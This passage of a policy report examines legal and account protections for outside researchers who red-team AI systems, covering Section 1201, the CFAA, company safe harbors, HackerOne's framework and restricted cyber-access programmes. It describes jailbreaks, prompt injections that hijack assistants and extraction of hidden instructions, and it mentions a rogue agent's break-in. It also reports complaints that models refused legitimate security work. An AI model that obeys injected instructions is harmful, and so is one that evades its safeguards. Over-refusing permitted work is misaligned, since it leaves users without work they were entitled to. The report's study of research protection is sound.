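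The evidence of harm had the same defect. The Register accepted Midjourney's bans and the cut-down *Masterkey* experiment as some evidence that companies obstruct research, but neither showed that Section 1201 had deterred anyone. The *Masterkey* researchers never said that they would otherwise have circumvented the account checks and rate limits on Baidu's chatbot, or that copyright law had deterred them. There was also no sign that Midjourney had threatened Reid Southen with a Section 1201 claim.

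The Register concluded that the obstacle was the companies' control of closed platforms, which would remain "regardless of the prohibition on circumvention". She recommended refusing the exemption as unnecessary, and thought granting it could do harm by implying that researchers outside its terms were breaking the law when they probably weren't. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) records that the Librarian adopted final regulations based on her recommendation, effective 28 October.

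### Why researchers gained and lost by it

Researchers gained a useful legal argument from the refusal. A company that sued one of them under Section 1201 for opening a second account or writing a hostile prompt would have to explain why the Copyright Office was wrong. The exemption's supporters had asked for such a statement if they couldn't have the exemption itself. Suzy Wilson, an Office official, told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

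An exemption would have been firmer, because it is a regulation that stops the ban from applying to those it covers. The Register's reading of the statute is an opinion that a court may or may not find persuasive. She also limited her findings to the conduct "described in the record" and to what is likely, so a new kind of lock, or a new way of getting past one, could produce a different answer. Researchers who wanted a document to show their university's lawyers got about thirty pages of careful reasoning that concludes against an exemption.

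The practical disappointment was larger, but an exemption wouldn't have cured it, because it could not have reopened Southen's accounts or released anyone from OpenAI's terms. The Register used the safe-harbor campaigners' own paper against them, quoting their concession that legal protection doesn't prevent suspensions. She was right about that, and it is a good reason to treat Section 1201 as a minor part of the problem. Her reasoning is less reassuring under the CFAA than it seems. Opening a new account with valid credentials may not be circumvention under Section 1201, but after an express ban it could still be access "without authorization" under the CFAA.

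### The advice that the Register did not take

The law required the Register to consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA recommended that she grant an exemption if she found that any of the researchers' methods fell within Section 1201.

NTIA and the Copyright Office both thought that breaking terms of service, opening new accounts and working around rate limits probably weren't circumvention, and NTIA urged the Office to say so plainly. Their main legal disagreement was over a model's hidden instructions. NTIA thought that a researcher who uses a prompt to extract instructions that a model was trained not to reveal has circumvented a technical measure. The Register thought this unlikely on the evidence before her.

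NTIA's support for the exemption depended on this narrow point. If Section 1201 covers at least one research method, it can deter researchers, and NTIA believed those who said that it did. NTIA answered the objection about contracts by comparing penalties. Breaching a user agreement may carry a small penalty, while liability under Section 1201 can be substantial, so a researcher willing to risk the first may still be afraid of the second. That argument is logically sound, but the Register replied that nobody had named a project that was dropped for fear of Section 1201. NTIA's main evidence came from the campaigners' own paper, open letter and submissions.

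As a fallback, NTIA suggested that the Office read the existing security exemption as covering some AI research, on the theory that a biased or infringing output might itself be a "security flaw or vulnerability". Those words also appear in the Justice Department's charging policy, so an official reading of them might have helped with the CFAA too. The Register declined. Nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption. It also applies only to devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired or to systems whose owner has given permission, so it would have excluded most tests of hosted chatbots anyway.

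NTIA wanted a new exemption without those conditions. The Register had "significant reservations" about letting people circumvent locks on servers they have no right to access. Running a large model costs money, and she worried that heavy use by people who had circumvented the controls could affect companies' ability to offer free or cheap services. Exemptions that let people modify equipment they own, such as tractors, don't raise that problem.

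The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner both wrote in strong support of AI research that goes beyond security, according to NTIA. But the outcome of the proceeding depended on whether Section 1201 was the obstacle to that research, which their support could not prove.

### The proceeding now under way

The tenth proceeding, which opened in June 2026, offers a chance to try again. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) lists 24 August as the deadline for petitions. On 28 October the Office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. It also announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew enough opposition to need a full hearing of the evidence. The exemption for good-faith security research is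 therefore on course to continue until October 2030.

The Office names only Class 8 in its summary, on getting around software locks to make repairs, so the summary does not show whether any other class concerns AI research. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. The new exemptions would take effect in October 2027.

To overcome the 2024 findings, supporters of a new request for a Section 1201 exemption for AI research would need to identify a technical barrier that researchers have to break, such as an authentication system, and not merely use against the rules. They would also need a witness who had abandoned a particular study because of Section 1201. Such people may exist, but the last proceeding ran for more than a year without producing one. A second refusal on the same grounds would not leave researchers much worse off,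 and it might strengthen the view that their ordinary methods are lawful.

NTIA complained in 2024 that granting exemptions only every three years works badly for fast-moving technology. The evidence in the last proceeding concerned models from 2023, before ordinary customers had assistants that could act on their email and bank accounts.

### What remains after both laws

Even if a court read both statutes so favourably to researchers that no prompt could be unauthorized access or circumvention, the company could still close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. Damages would often be hard to prove, because answering a set of test questions costs the company very little, but a court order to stop testing or to stop using the results could hurt a researcher more than paying damages. NTIA's draft of the exemption stated that it would not protect anyone from liability under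 other laws, including the CFAA.

State laws add to the risk, because every American state has its own computer crime law and some are broader than the federal one. California's is especially relevant because so many AI companies have their headquarters there. It applies to people who knowingly access a computer and take or use data "without permission". In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), a federal appeal court held that this does not require unauthorized access, since someone with a valid login can still take data without permission. The *Van Buren* test, which asks whether a person was entitled to access the system, is therefore of little use as a defense under California's law. California also lets the owner of the computer or data sue.

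Researchers outside the United States also have to consider local law. EU countries must criminalise intentional access to an information system without right, at least where the intruder infringes a security measure and the case isn't minor. The same question therefore arises about whether a guardrail is a security measure. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter. It covers anyone who knowingly causes a computer to perform a function with intent to gain unauthorised access to a program or data, and prosecutors don't have to show that the person defeated any security.

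### Legal protection for security researchers in other countries

A few governments have written protection for good-faith hackers into statute, which is what American researchers lack under the CFAA.

Since February 2023, Belgium has allowed people to look for vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's consent, and it kept this protection when it passed a new cybersecurity law in 2024. They must have no intent to defraud or cause harm, do no more than is necessary to demonstrate the flaw, and report it promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They may not publish the flaw without the centre's agreement. The protection covers systems located in Belgium, so it would give little protection to a researcher in Brussels testing a chatbot hosted in Virginia.

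Portugal followed in December 2025 by adding an article to its cybercrime law that exempts some security research from punishment. Some of its conditions are stricter. Researchers may not seek financial gain beyond their normal pay. They must immediately report what they find, avoid disrupting the service or altering data, respect data protection law, and, within ten days of the fix, delete any data they obtained. The article also prohibits several techniques, including phishing and attacks that overload a system.

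In Britain, security professionals have campaigned for years for a defence to the Computer Misuse Act. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, as long as they meet certain safeguards, but his statement did not change the law.

All three measures cover vulnerabilities, so their usefulness to AI researchers depends on how broadly that term is defined. The Belgian and Portuguese rules accompany national laws implementing NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, which defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". A prompt that makes an assistant forward a user's private email would clearly reveal a vulnerability. A chatbot's tendency to give women worse medical advice probably would not count as one, because there is no attacker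 and nothing to exploit. EU law does define a cyber threat broadly, as anything that could adversely affect information systems, their users or other people, so a lawyer could argue that it covers harmful outputs. That would be a strained reading of a law written for network security, and a researcher who relied on it would risk a court rejecting it.

These laws also protect people mainly from prosecution, so a researcher who met every condition could still lose their account. The Belgian and Portuguese conditions about reporting quickly suit a flaw that a company can patch in a week much better than they suit a study of political bias. The finding of such a study may be a pattern across 10,000 answers, the model's owner may dispute that it is a flaw, and the researcher's purpose is to publish it.

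## Company promises not to sue researchers

Most of the lawsuits that outside researchers fear would be brought only by an AI company, so the company can remove much of the risk by promising not to sue. Software makers have made such promises to security researchers for years. The 2024 campaign asked AI developers to make the same promise to people looking for any kind of flaw, including harmful outputs that usage policies forbid.

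### The March 2024 campaign

Longpre and 22 co-authors released their paper on 5 March 2024 alongside the open letter, which drew more than 350 signatures. The signatories included AI researchers, the investigative journalist Julia Angwin, the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The campaigners sent the letter to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Midjourney. The paper also examined the policies of two smaller developers, Cohere and Inflection.

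According to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), the open letter's signatories asked for a legal safe harbor for good-faith research on safety, security and trustworthiness that followed established disclosure rules. They also asked for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications for access, partly to prevent unfair suspensions.

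The model for the legal part came from social media. In 2022 the Knight First Amendment Institute published a proposal by Alex Abdo and four co-authors for a safe harbor in law for researchers and journalists who study online platforms. Protection would depend on how people did the research, not who they were, so nobody would need a university post or advance approval. A researcher who was sued would have to show that they had followed the rules. Abdo and his co-authors argued that this would not help malicious users, who would break the rules and be as exposed to lawsuits as before.

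The 2024 campaigners kept that design but asked companies, not legislators, to provide the protection. They drafted a commitment for companies to adopt.

### What each clause would do

The draft opens with a general promise not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against good-faith researchers who follow the company's vulnerability disclosure policy. The word "threaten" matters because a lawyer's letter can end a project without a lawsuit. Four more specific clauses follow.

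In one clause, the company waives any claim under Section 1201 for bypassing the technical measures that protect its services. This stops the company from suing, but it does not necessarily make the conduct lawful. The statute defines circumvention as bypassing a technical measure without the copyright owner's authority, and a company that only waives its own claim has not clearly granted that authority. The Copyright Office's October 2024 findings also made the clause less necessary than it had seemed.

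The CFAA clause is more powerful. In it, the company declares the research "authorized" under that act and similar state laws. This removes an element of the offence, so prosecutors would struggle to prove hacking if the computer's owner had given written permission. They could still argue that a tester had gone beyond the disclosure policy and therefore beyond the permission. The draft also doesn't cover cases where a company has authorized research in general but has told a particular researcher to stop.

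The CFAA clause in the campaigners' draft authorizes "your security research", which closely resembles the standard promises for traditional software, although the campaigners meant to protect research on every kind of flaw. The draft does define its scope to include behaviour that the usage policy forbids. But if a company copied the clause word for word, its lawyers could still argue that it did not authorize a study of racial bias.

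Another clause waives, for the research only, any terms of service that would prohibit it. The waiver addresses breach of contract, the claim a chatbot tester is most likely to face. Without it, a promise not to sue would still leave the tester in breach, which might trouble a university's lawyers even if the company never sued. The waiver also helps under the CFAA, because the Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren* whether a contract can put part of a system off limits.

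Under the last clause, if someone else sues the researcher, the company will take steps to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. That could be useful evidence. The open letter asked companies to "indemnify" research, which normally means covering a person's losses, but the draft commitment doesn't promise to pay a researcher's damages or legal fees.

In return, researchers would test only systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting the service or violating anyone's privacy. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing the details would break the law. The campaigners' most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith.

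### How companies responded in 2024

OpenAI was the first company to act, widening its existing safe harbor for security research in late January 2024 after seeing an early draft of the paper. The safe harbor now included "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered it the closest to a full legal safe harbor among the seven companies, but found it unclear which activities OpenAI meant to protect. The word "academic" could also exclude journalists, as well as artists such as Southen.

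Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks on its API. Testers had to report any forbidden outputs immediately and could use them only to document the results responsibly. Cohere thus permitted testing that other companies banned, but it did not explicitly promise not to sue testers. Anthropic and Meta promised not to sue over security research, but kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. Inflection and Midjourney offered nothing comparable.

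The campaign did not lead many companies to make new promises. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that some companies supported the idea but many legal teams were averse to risk. Several had said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. Some of the same authors wrote in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but they based this on the review in their 2024 paper.

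### What the policies cover in 2026

Since then, developers have done more to invite reports about AI-specific flaws, but they still mostly exclude harmful outputs. Whether they include a flaw usually depends on whether an attacker could use it against somebody else.

OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that don't count as conventional security flaws. It accepts prompt injections that hijack another person's AI assistant and make it leak information or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts other harmful actions by OpenAI's assistants if the harm is plausible and material. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, are out of scope, although OpenAI periodically runs private bounties on particular dangers such as biological risks. The company may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly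 to user harm and have a discrete fix. A tendency to give worse advice to one group of users might harm them directly but lack a discrete fix.

Neither OpenAI's announcement of that bounty nor its short security page contains a promise about lawsuits or repeats the 2024 wording about academic model safety research. The security page refers researchers to the detailed rules of OpenAI's main bounty, and testers who hope to rely on the 2024 protection have to find it there.

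Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes red teaming, adversarial testing of its models and "content issues". The company's bug bounty rules of May 2026 also exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks people to email such findings with enough detail to reproduce them. But its promise not to sue covers only research that follows the policy, so people who report jailbreaks are not clearly protected.

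Google has run bounties for AI flaws since October 2023, when *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023) announced a programme for generative AI. In October 2025 it launched a separate AI programme and told researchers to report jailbreaks and other content problems through the feedback tools in its products rather than through the programme. Meta's protection in early 2024 covered privacy and security flaws in Llama 2, such as leaks of training data, but not harmful text in general. xAI similarly directs reports of security flaws to its bounty and reports of jailbreaks to a safety team's email address.

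Researchers' freedom to publish also varies. Anthropic supports their right to disclose vulnerabilities, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company gives written confirmation. The policy itself sets no deadline for this, though it also refers researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines. Under the campaigners' draft, researchers would normally know from the start when they could publish. OpenAI's 2023 bounty rules also required confidentiality until the company authorised release, with a target of 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Google has traditionally asked security researchers for reasonable advance notice, which gives them more control over when they publish.

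These rules, like the Belgian and Portuguese reporting conditions, suit reports of security flaws better than studies of political bias. Anthropic excludes findings about harmful outputs from its programme, so a researcher with such a finding can't easily tell whether the duty to wait for confirmation applies.

Smaller developers are often less prepared. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks at all. Where companies did address particular AI problems, they put model extraction (copying a model through its answers) in scope 90% of the time, prompt injection 71%, harmful output 45%, jailbreaking 27% and hallucination 17%. Yet most of the 320 public incidents that the researchers compared with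 these companies' policies involved unsafe content, so companies were less likely to invite reports about the kind of problem that most often became public.

Some of these exclusions have a reasonable explanation. A company can pay for a security bug, fix it and close the report, whereas a clever tester can produce new jailbreaks almost indefinitely. When OpenAI launched its first bounty in 2023, it said that model safety problems often require substantial research and a broader approach. These are good reasons not to pay for every rude answer, but they do little to justify keeping the right to sue the person who found it. Companies could make their promise not to sue much wider than their offer to pay, at little cost, but most have used one list of exclusions for both.

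### HackerOne's standard promise

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made promise that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). It accompanies the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which the company introduced in 2022 for research on ordinary software.

In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, explained why the framework was needed. HackerOne had asked the Justice Department how its 2022 charging policy applied to AI research. Without further guidance, Cohen wanted companies to advocate for AI testing as the security industry had for independent hackers. Years of advocacy by that industry had helped persuade the department that those hackers were useful.

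HackerOne's new *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines the research it protects better than the campaigners' draft did. It covers good-faith testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include bias and harmful outputs. A company that adopts it treats such research as authorized, exempts it from conflicting terms of service, and promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical measures. If a third party sues, the company will confirm on request that the research was in good faith, as far as it has the information. The protection may not cover researchers who demand payment before revealing a flaw or who copy the system to build a competing product.

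The research must also have been "reported to us while this program is active", so academics who publish a paper comparing several chatbots without first filing a report with each company may get no protection.

HackerOne turns on the Gold Standard by default for new customers, but they have to opt in to the AI version. A customer that adopts it can't turn it off without HackerOne's help. HackerOne advises customers not to decide on their own whether research was in good faith, and never to withdraw protection retroactively. This is good advice, but it appears in HackerOne's guidance and not in the text customers adopt, so a researcher might have trouble enforcing it.

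HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the AI version, and no leading AI developer appears to have publicised adopting it since. A company may adopt it without an announcement, because HackerOne marks adoption with a badge on the company's page. Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne, but the platform's record of Anthropic's May 2026 rules lists no AI safe harbor. The record of an older Anthropic reporting programme, which closed that month (Anthropic, 2026), lists the Gold Standard as adopted but doesn't mention the AI version. Until large developers adopt it, HackerOne's text is mainly useful as evidence that a broad promise can fit on one page.

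### Where a private promise stops

A company can promise not to call the police, and it can authorize access to its own computers, which weakens any hacking charge, but it cannot stop prosecutors from bringing charges. Some outputs are also illegal to create on any system. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that their proposal covered only civil liability, and that knowingly generating certain images or videos can be a crime even for a red teamer. They recommended that governments issue guidance for such tests and, where appropriate, protect them in law. They wrote their clauses for American law, so a researcher in Britain or Germany would need to check whether the promise has the same effect there.

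A company cannot waive other people's claims. If an artist shows that an image generator reproduces film stills, the film studio could sue the artist over the copies even if the generator's owner keeps its promise. HackerOne's statement expressly excludes third-party systems, so people testing a product built on another company's model still have no promise from that model's developer. GitHub, the code-hosting company, partly addresses this problem in its bug bounty program. Before it shares details of a report with an affected third party, it tells the researcher and gets the third party's commitment not to sue. An AI company could do the same with its suppliers.

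Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic reserves the right to amend its policy at any time, but vulnerabilities that researchers have already disclosed remain under the policy in force at the time. This is valuable protection for finished work, but it does less for someone nine months into a study who has not yet reported anything. American courts can sometimes hold a company to a promise on which another person reasonably relied, but a researcher would have to go to court to find out, which the promise was meant to prevent.

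Finally, each promise covers only one company, so a researcher comparing five chatbots may need to follow five sets of rules about scope, reporting and publication. The strictest publication rule could delay the whole paper. HackerOne compares standard safe harbors to Creative Commons licences, which spare people from reading a new contract for every photograph. A standard text would make the comparison study much easier, but only if all five companies adopted it, and a company with problems to hide would have less reason to do so than the others.

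### Promises or a statute

Companies can make voluntary promises faster than legislatures can pass laws. OpenAI widened its policy more than a month before the paper it was responding to came out. Companies can also fit the rules to their products. Testers of an assistant that sends emails need rules about other people's inboxes, which would be irrelevant to an image generator.

These promises can also benefit companies. HackerOne says a clear authorisation may help a company show that a researcher's access was not a data breach it must report under privacy law. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, is a member of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a nonprofit that hoped voluntary programmes would teach organisations how to use reports of harm to make repairs.

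Voluntary commitments on AI have a less encouraging record. In July 2023 leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report "issues and vulnerabilities". Almost a year later Klyman and colleagues judged that few had kept the pledge, because the companies rewarded reports of security flaws but offered little protection for safety research. Company policies in 2026 give better protection to research on AI assistants, but protection for research on harmful outputs has not improved much.

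In their memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, the three campaigners therefore asked Congress to expand a Defense Department bounty for AI security flaws to include "unsafe model behaviors". They also wanted legal protection for AI researchers in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on access to social media data. Section 9 of that bill would have created a safe harbor for research on social media platforms, much as Abdo and his co-authors had proposed, but it probably left out generative AI. The memo includes draft legislation for the bounty but not for the safe harbor, which is harder to write.

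The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a later Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report dangers or violations at AI companies, but not outsiders with ordinary accounts.

A statute could protect researchers from prosecution and from lawsuits by third parties. It would also apply to companies that refuse to promise anything, and it would remain in force after a change of management. These advantages address most of the weaknesses of private promises. But a statute can miss a new technology. The social media bill's safe harbor covered the platforms its drafters knew about, so if Congress had passed it in that form, AI researchers would still have needed companies' promises or another act.

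Legislators would also have to take the risk of misuse more seriously than the memo does. Some published methods will reach people who could not have found them alone, which is why the campaigners' own draft lets companies keep dangerous details confidential for a time. Klyman and colleagues were too confident when they wrote that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks" because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. Longpre and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the trade-offs needed more empirical study and that their proposal would benefit from more engagement with its critics.

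## Protecting researchers' accounts and access

A company that promises not to sue researchers can still close their accounts, and researchers are far more likely to lose an account than to be sued. The company can close an account at almost no expense, without going to court and often without a human decision. Waiving the terms of service for research doesn't fully solve this, because companies also reserve the right to drop customers they consider risky. In their post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the campaigners wrote that legal promises also leave rate limits in place.

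Longpre and colleagues drafted a technical safe harbor, under which a company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. The company would not restrict a study for being against its interests, and it would offer independent review of research proposals, a transparent appeals process, and reinstatement for researchers it had wrongly penalised. "All reasonable efforts" is weaker than the flat promise never to sue, probably because the decision is harder. A company can take months to identify a tester before deciding whether to sue, but a moderation system has to act while the prompts are still arriving.

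### Why misuse detection catches testers

Companies use automated systems, backed by human reviewers, to detect misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) illustrates how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate. In its example, the developer temporarily suspends the accounts of users who repeatedly make suspicious requests. If they continue, it warns them and then bans them.

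An outside researcher would move up that scale quickly. To learn how often a chatbot helps with fraud, a tester has to ask about fraud hundreds of times, vary the wording and continue after refusals, much as a fraudster would. Red teaming imitates attackers deliberately, so a more realistic test is harder to distinguish from an attack. The red team in the safety case, for example, tries to evade the safeguards and get harmful answers, and it has at least the resources of a novice criminal.

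Asking users about their purpose doesn't help much, because attackers lie. In some recent break-ins, attackers deceived AI models by claiming to do legitimate defence work, according to *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Aaj News. But refusing everyone also blocks defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wanted to analyse data from a break-in by a rogue agent built with OpenAI technology. Leading American models declined because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model.

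To tell testers from attackers, a company needs information from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity, a plan filed in advance or an institution willing to vouch for the user. Longpre and colleagues proposed two ways to provide this information. They sometimes described the protection for testers as an exemption from moderation, which could mean turning the filters off. Most testers need the filters on because they are studying them as part of the product. The only protection these testers need is to keep their accounts when a test triggers a filter.

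### Review before the research starts

Suppose Grace, a doctoral student in Nairobi, suspects that a chatbot gives more dangerous answers about self-harm in Swahili than in English. She plans to send 2,000 prompts in each language, many of which will break the usage policy.

In the first design, the company lets universities, public bodies and nonprofits approve researchers on its behalf. The campaigners wanted the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme through which developers already gave researchers credits, to help choose these partners. Grace applies to a partner, which reviews her plan and issues an API key that the company can trace to the partner. When her prompts set off the detectors, the company can see where they came from and leave the account open. If she used the key to write phishing emails, the partner would be accountable.

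This takes the decision away from the people who might be embarrassed by what Grace finds in their product, and spares the company much of the work of reviewing applications. The University of Michigan set a precedent in social media research when it acted as the intermediary for independent access to Meta's user data.

The design fails if Grace can't find a partner. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that a company might choose very few partners or exclude its critics. A partner might also reject her study. A university that is held responsible for misuse has an incentive to refuse the projects that look most like misuse, and 2,000 questions about self-harm would worry many committees.

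The key also creates scientific problems. It gives access to the API, and API results are a poor guide to the app that people in Nairobi use. It also identifies her traffic as research, so she has to trust the company to give her the same model and filters as everyone else.

### Review after a suspension

In the second design, Grace can start without anyone's approval, and she can appeal if the company suspends her. Longpre and colleagues' detailed version still requires her to register first. She gives her name, API key, university, co-investigators, research focus and timetable, and lists the forbidden topics she intends to raise. She reports any flaws through the same platform, so the company can match them to her registration.

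If a detector flags a researcher's account, the company looks for a registration and may suspend her if it finds none. If she has registered, it checks whether she belongs to a recognised research institution, whether the forbidden prompts match her stated topics and dates, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw too early. If she passes these checks but the company still has concerns, it can suspend the account and then send its reasons to her supervisor or university.

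Grace can then appeal, ideally to an impartial outside reviewer who applies published criteria and decides within a fixed period, such as 30 days. The company may ask her department whether it supports the work. If the reviewer finds that she acted in good faith, the company restores her account.

Even if Grace's appeal succeeds, the 30-day wait could ruin the study. If the company updates the model during that time, she can't combine the answers she collected before the update with those she collects afterward. When she registers, she also has to tell the company what she is looking for. The company might then fix the Swahili answers before she has measured them, which would help users but destroy the evidence of what they had been getting. Red teaming is also often exploratory. If she noticed that the chatbot also gave dangerous drug doses in Swahili, following that up would take her outside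 her registered topics.

The affiliation check is the most serious weakness. Reid Southen, the film artist whom Midjourney banned repeatedly, co-wrote the proposal but would probably have failed this check. The campaigners' legal safe harbor applies regardless of who the researcher is. Their technical safe harbor partly departs from that principle, because a company can check someone's university much faster than it can judge their conduct.

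Companies have adopted parts of the second design. In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic and Google now accept appeals too, but without the independent reviewer the campaigners wanted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, again recommends protecting good-faith testers from suspensions as well as lawsuits. Researchers would have to show that they had met the conditions, if necessary after a dispute had begun. Companies could start without legislation by publishing explicit permission to test and promising not to retaliate over critical findings.

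### What researchers can apply for in late 2026

Companies have mostly offered access by application, and much of it is for people who want to use a model rather than test one. For example, Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants*, which accepted applications until 2 August 2026, offered people studying rare diseases credits for the company's generally available models. Such credits would pay for Grace's prompts but wouldn't give her permission to send the forbidden ones.

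OpenAI has a network of outside red teamers, but it selects the members and commissions their work. CyberScoop reported that some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year, and that there is a separate application route for researchers working on AI safety and misuse.

The largest change in 2026 has been the growth of restricted models. In April Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's broader approach. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing, its initiative for securing critical software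 with Mythos, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. On 30 September Google also withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The current version of Mythos uses the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells more widely with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs biologists to a Life Sciences Verification Program and security teams to a separate cybersecurity programme. Anthropic updated the cybersecurity programme's rules in October and publishes them in *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak Trusted Access.

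| Level of access | Can individuals apply? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Yes, with a paid plan | Users must adopt stronger login security and stop using API keys by 15 December 2026 |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | No | Organisations must attest to security controls |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | No | Anthropic reviews each organisation in depth with the US government |
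| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Yes, from age 18 | The newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, keep their standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | No, though some individuals have exceptions | Open to approved businesses |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | No | Requires separate approval in addition to Daybreak Red |

Anthropic verifies applicants' identities, asks them to describe their security work and aims to reply within seven business days. By default, it keeps data from Mythos for 30 days to monitor for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access later. OpenAI considers applicants' identity, the risks, the intended use and their ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Neither company's help page gives the number of applicants accepted or refused, or any rule on publishing results.

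These programmes are not technical safe harbors, because they give approved specialists no new right to test the models' own safeguards. Anthropic's email *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), published by a successful applicant, states that basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work will no longer be blocked by default. But this refers to using Claude to test other systems, and Anthropic's usage policy "still applies in full". OpenAI likewise limits Daybreak to systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test, such as their own organisation's servers.

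Restricted access could still help some outside researchers. Someone with access to both Fable and Mythos could compare their answers to learn how much of Fable's caution comes from its added safeguards. Neither programme would help Grace, who is studying self-harm in the ordinary app.

### Complaints from people the safeguards blocked

Most published complaints come from security workers who were using AI as a tool. These complaints are useful evidence of how well the safeguards distinguish good purposes from bad ones, though people who had no trouble are less likely to write about their experience.

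Helton (2026) reported in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, refused to look for interesting patterns in the settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, complained that Fable treated a request to write secure code as cybersecurity work and passed it to an older model. He guessed that the guardrails were "keyword based", according to Franceschi-Bicchierai in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in a newsletter, describes how Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests from a team working on its own software.

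The application process annoys people too. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer said Claude Code stopped during a one-line security fix to their own product. To get an exemption, the engineer would have had to show an identity document, give up any exemption from data retention and wait several days for an answer that might be no. The engineer pointed out that criminals can avoid applying by using models without safeguards.

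AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a much better experience, in which its author was blocked in the morning and approved within three hours. The author concluded that the block had been right, and thought early approvals favoured people with public work tied to a particular organisation, such as conference talks or published vulnerabilities. This is one person's reading of a small group, but it suggests the process is fast for people who are already well known in the field.

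None of these people described a formal rejection, so their complaints show that safeguards interrupt legitimate work but not how often companies turn away qualified applicants. Some security vendors have responded by running downloadable models themselves, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). Outside researchers studying Claude can't do the same, because they can't learn how Claude behaves by testing another model.

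### Danger, cost and favouritism

The companies have a strong case for restricting some capabilities. Someone using a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software could do great damage before their account was closed. OpenAI argues that the risk depends on the user as well as the model, so verifying users allows wider access than a single rule for everybody would. A research job doesn't prove that someone's purpose is harmless. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports a case in which the company decided that the researchers' purpose was not harmless.

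But the danger of unfiltered models is a poor reason to refuse a technical safe harbor for most outside research. Grace wants to use the product the company already sells to the public, with every safeguard on. If she gets a harmful answer, so could any other customer who asked the same question. Keeping her account open would give her more chances to find such answers. That is a real risk if she is lying about her purpose, but a much smaller one than giving her a model trained to write exploits.

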